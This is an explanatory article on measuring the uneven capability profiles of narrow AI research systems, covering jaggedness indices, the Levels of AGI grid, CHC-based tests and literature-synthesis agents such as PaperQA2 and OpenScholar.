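# Capability profiles of narrow but superhuman AI research systems

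## What a capability profile is and what makes a research system narrow

A capability profile is an AI system's measured performance on each ability in a list, compared with a stated human baseline. For systems that do scientific research, the profile is usually very uneven. A system may do one part of the work far faster than a team of experts but fail at something a junior assistant does easily.

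In *The Shape of AI*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School describes a research team that used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model now several generations old, to redo and update an entire issue of twelve Cochrane reviews. These reviews pool many medical studies to establish what the evidence supports. The job took two days, compared with roughly twelve work-years by the usual method. The system screened more than 146,000 citations, read the full papers, extracted the data and ran the statistics, and by Mollick's account it was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or, as human reviewers routinely do, email a study's authors to ask for unpublished data. Those gaps accounted for under 1% of the errors, but a person who knew how science gets done in practice still had to deal with the leftover cases.

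Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a September 2023 Harvard working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. In a randomised trial with 758 management consultants, GPT-4 made people faster and better at tasks inside its "frontier" but 19 percentage points less likely to be correct outside it, although the tasks seemed about equally hard. The paper describes how AI affects the people who work with it, while later writers mostly use the word to describe the AI system itself.

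### Models, scaffolds and benchmarks

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can answer questions, summarise papers and write code, but by itself it only produces text. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. An agent is a model in a scaffold that lets it act repeatedly towards a goal. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), an agent with a scientific goal splits it into subtasks, searches for information, picks tools and runs them, writes and executes code, inspects the intermediate output, finds errors and changes its plan. Many designs divide these jobs among components, with one planning, another searching the literature and another criticising the draft.

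The two gaps in the Cochrane case look like gaps in the scaffold. A model that can write a letter can write to a study's authors once it is connected to an email account. So a capability profile is a property of the whole system, model plus scaffold, and changing the scaffold can alter the profile without any change to the model.

Most of the measurements in a profile come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with set scoring rules. CORE-Bench, for example, supplies the code and data behind a published paper, and the system has to rerun the code and confirm that the results match. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that the test no longer separated good systems from better ones. Original research requires the ability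 to reproduce results, but it also requires much more, so even a perfect score covers only one of the capabilities in a profile.

### Two senses of "narrow"

People call a research system narrow for two reasons. A system is narrow by design if someone built, trained or equipped it for one kind of research task, whatever else the underlying model could do. It is narrow in ability if it can do little outside one kind of task.

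AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino-acid sequence, is narrow in both senses. It learned from one kind of data and cannot follow an instruction to summarise a paper. King describes how, before such a predictive model starts, people define the problem, fix the form of the inputs and outputs, select the training data and decide what counts as success. The Cochrane system is narrow only by design. The team prompted and equipped GPT-4.1 for systematic reviews, but the same model can also write software or discuss philosophy.

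The term "narrow AI" covers systems that are limited for different reasons. A specialist like AlphaFold is limited by its training, and those limits are hard to remove. When a general model is used in a research scaffold, whoever sets it up chooses the limits, and anyone with access to the model can choose different ones.

King classifies AI research systems by how much of the research cycle they cover. Predictive models are used to answer one kind of question. An assistant supports a scientist who directs it closely. An agentic system plans and runs computational research over many steps, and a self-driving laboratory chooses, performs and analyses physical experiments within a defined domain. King reserves the name "AI Scientist" for a system that integrates the whole cycle, from hypothesis to revised theory, and a language model does not qualify just by writing a research paper. He thinks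 the components of science can already be automated and that the hard part is integrating them.

Existing systems mostly support his view on integration. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) mapped more than fifty systems from 2022 to 2025 onto six stages of scientific work and found that most excel at two or three stages and remain rudimentary in the others.

### The stages of research

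To say where a system is strong one needs a list of the parts of research. Six will do for most purposes:

- finding and synthesising literature: locating what others have established and working out what it jointly supports;
- forming hypotheses: proposing explanations or ideas that deserve a test;
- designing experiments: turning a hypothesis into a plan, with variables, data and a protocol;
- carrying them out, in a laboratory or on a computer;
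- analysing results;
- choosing what to pursue, which includes knowing when to give up on a line of work.

Other lists divide the work differently. Tie and colleagues list six stages, with no separate stage for analysis and two for writing, one for turning results into prose and one for producing the full manuscript. But a fluent paper can report a worthless result, and that sort of failure probably begins in analysis and choice.

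The most detailed attempt at a list covers only AI research itself. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It breaks the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks under six headings: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Denain, Kwon and Ho want to track AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produces better AI. They worry that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of task a model can finish, and overlook the parts of the job that no one has measured. With a task list, one can check which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers.

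Official occupational data is too coarse to provide such a list. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database, describes about 1,000 jobs and the tasks in each, and O\*NET Center's *AI Impact Review* notes how much of the research on AI and employment relies on it. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed for that job is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. If a system were excellent at writing experiment code but terrible at deciding which experiment to run, this entry would not separate the two abilities.

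Denain, Kwon and Ho's remedy is to split a task into separate entries if AI could plausibly automate its two halves at very different times. The group on monitoring runs, for instance, covers watching a training run in progress, catching problems as they emerge and getting the run back on course, so a single entry in it is far more specific than anything in O\*NET. They split tasks that call for research judgement, or "taste", even more finely, because people disagree most about those.

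Each task also gets a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, the AI assists while a person leads the work. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Anthropic has since applied the scale to its own research. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company put 26% of its AI R&D at level 4 in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with more than 90% at level 3 or above and no measured area at level 5. These are the company's ratings of its own work. They show how much of the work AI does, but not how well it does it compared with a person, so they are not yet a capability profile.

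The three Epoch AI researchers acknowledge most of the list's weaknesses themselves. Their ratings are subjective. Some tasks may become unnecessary, since AI systems with other ways to communicate may not need to write each other memos. And if future systems make progress in a way that does not resemble human research, a list drawn from human workflows will not cover it, and neither will the six stages above.

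### Superhuman compared with whom, and at what

"Superhuman" means better than a stated human baseline on a stated measure. The baseline might be the average expert, the best expert or a team with its usual tools, and the measure might be speed, breadth or quality. A system can be superhuman by one baseline or measure and not by another. The Cochrane system's clearest lead was in speed. If its accuracy had been slightly worse than the reviewers', it would still have been superhuman in speed but subhuman in accuracy, and which of those mattered would depend on how the reader planned to use the review.

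The verdict can also flip when only the baseline changes. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with human entrants in AIME 2025, a fifteen-question American mathematics contest for strong school students. The entrants averaged 6.24 correct answers with a standard deviation of 3.5. The model averaged 13.20. Its distance above the human mean, in standard deviations, was therefore

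(13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 ≈ 1.99,

which puts it in about the top 3% of contestants if their scores follow a normal distribution. Against the average contestant the model is far superhuman, with more than twice the score. Against the best contestants it is not superhuman at all, because roughly three in a hundred did as well or better.

This contest could not have shown a model to be better than the best contestants, because contestants can also earn the maximum score of 15, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Gemini 3 Pro, the next model in the comparison, averaged 14.25, already close to that maximum.

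The comparison above is with people working without tools, which is fair enough for a contest but rather artificial for research, where everyone uses software. In the Google DeepMind paper "Position: Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) leave open whether a human baseline should include tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. In their example, the informative way to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough is to compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, since that is who would otherwise be driving. By the same reasoning, a literature-search system should have to outperform a librarian with a good database.

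### The grid of performance against generality

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed replacing this single threshold with a grid that has rows for performance and columns for generality. The "narrow" column covers a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and the "general" column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The grid's example systems date from 2023.

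| Level | Threshold | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, toxicity detectors | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none |
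| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

So the grid included narrow superhuman systems from the start, when its general column was still empty above the first level. The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill in question, so a system's English is compared with that of fluent writers. Level 5, in the bottom row, has the most demanding baseline possible. On this percentile scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro's contest result, somewhere between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the entrants, would count as Expert on that one task.

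A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on all or nearly all of the abilities listed, so it doesn't show spikes, the abilities in which a system far exceeds the human baseline. In September 2023 the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, so their level in the grid was Emerging. Morris and colleagues saw this problem and recommended that each model's documentation set out its mixture of levels, which is close to asking for a capability profile.

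The grid's columns are cruder than its rows. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to the grid's treatment of generality as a yes-or-no property. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they instead proposed five levels of generality, based on the range of tasks an agent has mastered. Such levels could be useful for describing research systems, because an agent that handles three of the six stages well does more than a "clearly scoped task" but is nowhere near general.

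Morris and colleagues placed systems in the grid by judgement. They call these placements approximate and say that unambiguous ones would need a standard benchmark, which they did not propose. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, found that existing measures still fail to cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

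## Measuring an uneven profile and comparing it with human cognition

A capability profile can have dozens of entries, so two profiles can be hard to compare at a glance. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues proposed a single number for how uneven a profile is, in the same Google DeepMind paper that compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AIME contestants. Their method converts each score into a distance from a human baseline, then measures how much those distances vary.

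### The jaggedness index

An evaluator first needs a list of abilities, which can be cognitive abilities such as reasoning and memory, practical skills such as coding, or the tasks people use AI for. Cognitive lists are short, usually ten to twenty entries, but it is unclear whether a high score on one entry means good work on a real task. Lists of practical skills are easier to interpret but can run to thousands of entries. The stages of research are closest to practical skills.

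The evaluator also needs a human baseline, drawn from either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. The baseline is a group average because no single person is equally good at everything. A model is "smooth" if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern and "jagged" if they are uneven relative to it.

For each ability, the evaluator computes a z-score, as in the AIME comparison, from the model's score x, the human mean μ and the human standard deviation σ:

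z = (x − μ) / σ

The next step is to clip this z-score at a limit C, so that anything above C counts as C and anything below −C counts as −C:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

Clipping keeps z from becoming infinite, or so large that it dominates the rest of the profile. Without clipping, z is infinite when no person can do a task at all, because every human score is zero and so σ is zero. Morris and colleagues use C = 3 as an example and suggest choosing a meaningful limit, such as the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance (z of 2.3 or 3.1).

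The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

J = √( (1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² )

Here N is the number of abilities and z̄′ is the mean of the clipped scores. J is 0 when a model is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every ability, so a model that is bad at every task can still be smooth. The largest possible value of J is C. The change between model generations is ΔJ = J(new) − J(old), which is negative when models are becoming smoother. Morris and colleagues think a large change could be an early warning for safety.

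The worked example uses two tests, AIME 2025 and ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles on which people average 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% on the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro scored 75%.

| Model | z, mathematics | z, visual reasoning | Mean | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

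With only two abilities, J is half the gap between them. Visual reasoning improved far more than mathematics did, so the gap shrank and ΔJ is about −0.6. The example illustrates the method and does not rank current models. Google has since replaced both models compared here, and two tests are far too few for a profile.

Ceilings like the one on AIME scores also distort J, and would do so on longer lists too. A model with perfect marks on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, and its J would be about 0.47. So any model that gets close to full marks on these tests will look fairly smooth, however uneven it is on harder work. Gemini 2.5 Pro had only half a standard deviation left to gain in mathematics but more than two and a half in visual reasoning, so further progress was almost bound to smooth the profile somewhat.

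### An invented research profile

Suppose an AI research system has the following z-scores relative to working scientists in its field. The numbers are invented, but the profile is plausible for a system that reads extremely well and controls laboratory equipment poorly.

| Ability | z | Clipped at C = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Literature | 8 | 3 |
| Hypotheses | 1 | 1 |
| Experimental design | 0.5 | 0.5 |
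| Analysis | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Research judgement | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bench work | −3 | −3 |
| Mean | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| J | 3.38 | 1.99 |

For the clipped column, the squared distances from the mean add up to 23.71. Dividing by six gives 3.95, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.99. Without clipping, the standard deviation is 3.38.

The clipped J would still be 1.99 if the system's literature score were 3 or 30, although these would be very different systems. If scientists' abilities follow a normal distribution, about one in 740 is at least three standard deviations above the mean, and a large institute may well employ such a person. Nobody is eight standard deviations above it. Clipping therefore removes the part of the profile that an institute could not get by hiring people.

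Clipping also changes what J mostly measures. Before clipping, the literature spike accounts for 63% of the squared distances. Afterwards it accounts for 25% and the robot's weakness in bench work accounts for 54%, so the clipped value of J, 1.99, mainly reflects that weakness.

Morris and colleagues mention the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median, as an alternative that outliers do not distort. For these six scores it is 1.5, and it would still be 1.5 if the literature score dropped from 8 to 3, so it hides the spike just as thoroughly. Statisticians like such measures because an extreme value is often a data error, but here it would be the main finding.

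J also does not show which abilities are high. If the scores for literature and bench work were swapped, the system would be excellent at laboratory work and unable to understand a paper, but J would be the same. The index also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the list of abilities. If bench work is split into two entries and the system scores −3 on both, the clipped J rises to 2.23, although the system has not changed. J is therefore most useful for comparing successive models on one fixed list, and it needs to be reported with the full profile, preferably with unclipped scores.

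### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll list of human abilities

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about how to classify mental abilities. The most widely used classification is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. It is based on factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. CHC is a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory below it, and narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones.

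Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned this theory into a test for AI. They define AGI as an AI with at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapted ten broad abilities from CHC, gave each a weight of 10% and specified tasks for each, many of them based on tests psychologists give to people. Anyone can grade a system by hand. Their scores for two OpenAI models, with ten points available per ability, are:

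| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for the definition still listed only these two models. Both are now old, so their individual scores are weak evidence about current systems. But the comparison shows that the total score can double while some ability scores stay the same. The standard deviation across the ten abilities even rose, from 2.7 points to 3.1.

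Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score. In their example, a system that scored 90% overall but 0% for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this by using a generalised mean, which raises each ability score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which is 57% for GPT-5. As p falls, weak abilities count for more. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is zero for GPT-5 because one of its ten scores is zero.

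The list has two gaps when applied to research systems. It leaves out physical abilities, which the full CHC theory includes, so nothing in it corresponds to bench work. It also stops at the level of a proficient adult, so it can reveal weaknesses but not superhuman strengths. A system that scores ten points for mathematics could be as capable as a good student or better than every living mathematician.

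### The general factor in people and in models

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little obvious in common. Researchers have since found the same pattern across many sets of tests and populations. To measure its strength, they compute the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. Psychologists call this sum the general factor, or g. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), g typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation.

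Researchers dispute whether g is a real capacity of the brain. The correlations between test scores could also arise because every test draws on an overlapping mixture of many small skills. Either way, a high score on one test imperfectly predicts high scores on others. If an applicant to a laboratory writes a brilliant analysis of the literature, the head of the laboratory has some reason to expect decent experimental design as well.

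Several researchers have applied the same statistics to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation, which is more than in humans. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

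There are some mundane reasons to expect such high numbers. Newer models are better than old ones at nearly everything, so a sample that spans several years will show strong correlations regardless of how the models work internally. When Krakauer subtracted the part of each score that the model's release date predicts, the share fell from 90% to 77%. Companies also train their models on much the same text, and many benchmarks overlap in what they test. Ilić and Gignac thought this overlap had probably inflated their result. They preferred to call the factor "achievement" rather than general intelligence, partly because they would expect general intelligence to show up on spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

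Even a perfect correlation across models would be compatible with extreme unevenness within each one. Take three imaginary systems with these z-scores:

| System | Literature | Bench work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −5 |
| B | 5 | −4 |
| C | 8 | −3 |

The system that is better at literature is always better at bench work too, and the correlation is exactly 1. But every system is far above people at one and far below them at the other, and the gap grows from 7 to 9 to 11 as the systems improve. A correlation shows whether the same systems score higher on both tests, not how either score compares with people's.

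*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for a set of AI systems and found that the systems' profiles were similar in shape and differed mostly in overall level. Language and knowledge of facts and concepts were among the strongest abilities in nearly all the systems. Planning actions and object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight, were among the weakest.

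Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale to six leading models of 2024, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. In verbal comprehension and working memory, the models were mostly at or above the 98th percentile of people. In perceptual reasoning, which involves puzzles with shapes and pictures, all were below the 1st percentile except Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reached the 10th. Its index scores were 145 for verbal comprehension and 81 for perceptual reasoning, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. This gap of more than four standard deviations would be very unusual in a person, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most even profile of the models that can be compared this way.

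So the laboratory head's inference does not hold for AI. A model's superb literature review is weak evidence that it can design an experiment. Earlier models' profiles do predict a new model's profile to some extent. If previous systems were much better at reading than at planning, the next one probably will be too, unless its developers have changed the training or the scaffold in a way that targets planning.

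Krakauer also sees signs that models are becoming more specialised. After he subtracts the general factor, scores on two sets of hard mathematics and science questions still rise together, as do scores on school arithmetic and short programming tasks, but most correlations between these groups turn negative. Some of this negative correlation results from the subtraction itself. The general factor weights the five tests almost equally, so each model's remaining scores sum to nearly zero. Their correlations should therefore average about −0.25 even without specialisation, and his average is −0.24. He also finds that the general factor's share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those from after September 2024, but the later group contains only four models, and he calls conclusions from samples this small provisional.

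### Memory, learning and transfer

People can keep only a few items in mind at once, and the Wechsler scale's number sequences stop at nine. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues needed sequences of up to 1,600 items to find where models begin to fail. A model's working memory is its context window, the amount of material it can take in at once, which can hold many scientific papers. Comparing the methods sections of forty studies is laborious for people mainly because they have to look up so much again. The models' advantage is clearest for text. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 full marks for textual working memory but only one point out of four for visual working memory, which covers images, scenes and video.

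Language models normally lack the lasting memory that human scientists rely on. A scientist who spends a year on a project remembers which reagent was unreliable and why the group abandoned an earlier design. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it retains nothing between sessions unless something outside the model stores it. That is why both models in the Hendrycks table score zero for memory storage. Developers compensate by putting a project's whole history into the context window or by giving the model files it can search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive, overload the model's attention and fail when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

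Researchers disagree about what a profile should measure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that evaluators should test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and ask what it accomplishes rather than how. A system that keeps good notes and consults them would then get credit for its memory. Burnell and colleagues admit the awkward consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. For someone choosing a research system, testing the whole system seems right, since the whole system will do the work. But the objection from Hendrycks and colleagues suggests that memory needs the hardest testing over long periods, because notes that suffice for an afternoon's analysis may be useless after three months.

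Learning from few cases was until recently one of the clearest human advantages. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts the player into an unfamiliar game and counts the actions needed to work out its rules and complete its levels. People can solve every game. At the benchmark's launch, every leading model the foundation tested scored below 1%. The trade publication R&D World reports that a later model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% with an adapter from OpenAI that preserves its hidden reasoning between calls. In that set-up it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels it completed, though it used considerable computation. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, when leading models work out a game's mechanics, they generally then play about as efficiently as people.

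Current models can therefore learn something new from limited experience, though the 99.9% result was achieved by the model together with its adapter, which changed what the model could retain from one call to the next. How far this ability extends to research is less clear, because a game responds immediately and by fixed rules, while an experiment may take a month and give a result that two experts interpret differently.

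Transfer means applying what was learned in one setting to another. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested it by presenting problems with the same mathematical structure as either written descriptions or pictures of balanced scales. Over successive generations of Google's Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, performance on the written version quickly approached mastery, while performance on the pictures improved much more slowly. If the models had a general grasp of the algebra and could read the pictures, the form should hardly affect their performance. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect a limit in the architecture but allow that the models may have had too little suitable visual training data. The practical worry for research is that a system might reason well about a result described in words but misread it in the original plot, gel or micrograph.

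In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes failures of transfer within text alone. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems, such as five of the kiwis someone picked being smaller than average, and every model they tested did substantially worse. Those models are well behind today's, so the size of the effect has probably changed. Mitchell also quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who argued that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

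### Mitchell's objection to human tests

Mitchell's main objection is that tests made for people assume things about the test-taker, for instance that they have not memorised thousands of books and a large part of the internet. A bar exam helps to predict whether someone can practise law because, in a person, the knowledge needed to pass usually comes with other abilities. If the assumption doesn't hold, the prediction may fail, even if all the answers are correct.

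Mitchell gives several examples of misleading scores. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had already seen the earlier problems or similar ones. An image classifier was highly accurate at identifying malignant skin lesions, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler. Developmental psychologists cannot rely on self-reports from babies, so they have spent years learning to design controls for this kind of error. Mitchell thinks AI researchers have not yet generally adopted comparable methods.

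*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes keeping the test questions private, so that no model could have trained on them, and having an independent party check both the questions and the results. Evaluators would test each ability with several tasks in different formats, so that a quirk of one format could not determine the score. People would take the same tests under the same conditions, including the same instructions and tools. The profile would show what percentage of the human sample the system outperforms on each ability, with a margin of uncertainty. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a simpler check for memorised answers, which is to rephrase the questions and see whether the score holds.

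This is still mostly a plan, though. Google DeepMind's announcement of *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the abilities with the largest gaps in testing. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking, such as noticing that one is unsure, and executive functions include planning and the flexibility to change course. A scientist needs both kinds of ability to recognise that a line of work has failed, so tests are most lacking for abilities closely related to research judgement.

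Part of Mitchell's objection would also hold even if test security were perfect. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that we don't yet know whether an adapted test item measures the same property in a machine as in a person, and that evidence that the test works for people cannot settle the question. DeepMind replies that a profile describes what a system accomplishes, not the mechanism behind it. This reply is fair if the reader only wants to know about the tested task, but weaker if the reader wants to use a high reasoning score to predict performance in experimental design, because that prediction relies on the pattern of correlations found in people.

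It is safer to test research systems on research itself, by asking both the system and human experts to synthesise a real body of literature or design a real experiment. The human sample in the DeepMind plan, adults with at least an upper secondary education, would be no use here because the comparison needs working scientists, whose time is expensive.

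## Finding and synthesising the literature

A systematic review, such as a Cochrane review, is the most thorough way to find out what is already known about a question. It requires a documented search for every relevant study, and reviewers may read thousands of titles and abstracts to find a few eligible ones. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of over a year between a review's registration and its publication. Most of that work is reading, so this is an obvious place to look for a spike in an AI system's capability profile.

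### From a question to a cited answer

Literature systems mostly rely on retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches for relevant passages and puts them into the model's context window, and the model writes its answer from those passages instead of from what it learned in training. Two well-documented examples are PaperQA2, from the non-profit FutureHouse (Skarlinski, Cox et al., *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, 2024), and OpenScholar, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) (Asai, He et al., *OpenScholar*, 2024).

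The system starts by turning the question into searches. OpenScholar runs three kinds. It writes keywords for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and takes the ten most-cited papers for each. It runs the original question through a web search engine. It also searches its own collection of 45 million open-access papers by meaning. The developers split these papers into more than 230 million blocks of 250 words and converted each block into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. OpenScholar converts the question in the same way and picks the 100 blocks with the closest numbers. No person could search on this scale, but the search has gaps. For instance, when a paper from the web search is behind a paywall, OpenScholar gets only the abstract.

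The numerical comparison is fast but crude, so a second model then ranks the passages by reading each one together with the question and scoring its relevance. In tests on questions that need several papers, OpenScholar gave the writing model only ten passages at the start, with no more than three from any one paper. Going from 45 million papers to ten passages leaves a lot of room for error, and the writing model can't detect that the ranking has dropped a study.

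PaperQA2 uses a model to summarise each of the top 30 passages in relation to the question and to score each summary. Accuracy was significantly higher with this step, but only if the summarising model was good enough. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the results were worse than with no summaries, presumably because its summaries left out important details.

PaperQA2 can also follow citations, both to the papers that a relevant study cites and to those that cite it. This significantly increased how often it found the right source. It can search again if the first results seem inadequate. A version that had to perform the same steps in a fixed order was significantly less accurate.

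OpenScholar then drafts an answer, lists up to three criticisms of the draft, retrieves more passages if a criticism requires them, revises, and finally checks that its claims have citations. When Asai and colleagues had a model compare first drafts with final versions, it rated the first draft better about 20% of the time, because the final version was over-edited or repetitive.

To compare many studies, a system also has to extract their claims and data. Tie and colleagues describe systems that extract the methods and numerical results, arrange them in tables and link each entry to its source. Scale helps here too, since a system examines the fortieth paper as thoroughly as the first.

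### PaperQA2 and the first claim of superhuman synthesis

Skarlinski and colleagues based their September 2024 claim on three tasks. The first used LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent biology papers. Each answer was in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. The human comparison group was nine people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in biology or a related science. They had about a week, could use any online tools, and earned $3 to $12 per question depending on performance.

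People and system could both decline to answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and precision is the share of attempted questions answered correctly. PaperQA2 had a precision of 85.2%, against 73.8% for the human group. Its accuracy was 66.0% against 67.7%, which is not a significant difference. These averages imply roughly the following results:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
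|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Human group | 68% | 24% | 8% |

PaperQA2 made about half as many mistakes as people did, largely because it declined to answer more often when the evidence was poor. It did not find more answers than they did. Declining to answer on poor evidence is valuable in a research assistant, but it is a narrower achievement than the paper's title suggests.

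Precision in the human group had a standard deviation of 9.6 points, so PaperQA2's precision was about 1.2 standard deviations above the human mean. If precision among such people follows a normal distribution, roughly one in nine would do at least as well. This result falls just short of Expert on the grid of Morris and colleagues, which is two levels below Superhuman. LitQA2 also tests whether a system can find one fact in one paper, which is retrieval more than synthesis.

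The second task came closer to synthesis. WikiCrow, a system built on PaperQA2, wrote encyclopedia articles about 240 human genes that already had substantial Wikipedia articles. Experts graded 375 statements from the two sets of articles without knowing which set each came from. The cited source did not support 13.5% of WikiCrow's statements, compared with 24.9% of Wikipedia's. WikiCrow also left fewer statements uncited, 3.5% compared with 13.6%. But volunteers write Wikipedia's articles, and a review by specialists in the gene would have been a harder comparison.

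WikiCrow's advantage in speed is much larger. An article took about eight minutes and cost $4.48. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) compares the eight minutes with the 10 to 40 hours that human editors report, and estimates a speed-up of roughly 75 to 300 times. The estimate covers only writing the article. Anyone relying on it would still want to check the article, which takes human time.

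### Searching for contradictions

The third task was to find claims that other papers contradict. People rarely attempt this systematically, because in principle it means comparing every claim in a paper with the whole literature. Another PaperQA2 system, ContraCrow, extracted about 35 claims from each of 93 biology papers and searched for evidence against each claim. It reported an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper. Human experts agreed with 70% of the sample they reviewed, and applying that rate to the average gives about 1.64 contradictions per paper.

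There are reasons to be careful with that number. Skarlinski and colleagues worried that ContraCrow's explanations might sway the experts, so they also gave experts the same passages without its reasoning. Without that reasoning, the experts agreed with each other on 75.5% of claims but with ContraCrow on only 60.4%. ContraCrow also seemed overconfident, since experts were no more likely to accept the contradictions it rated strongest than those it rated lower.

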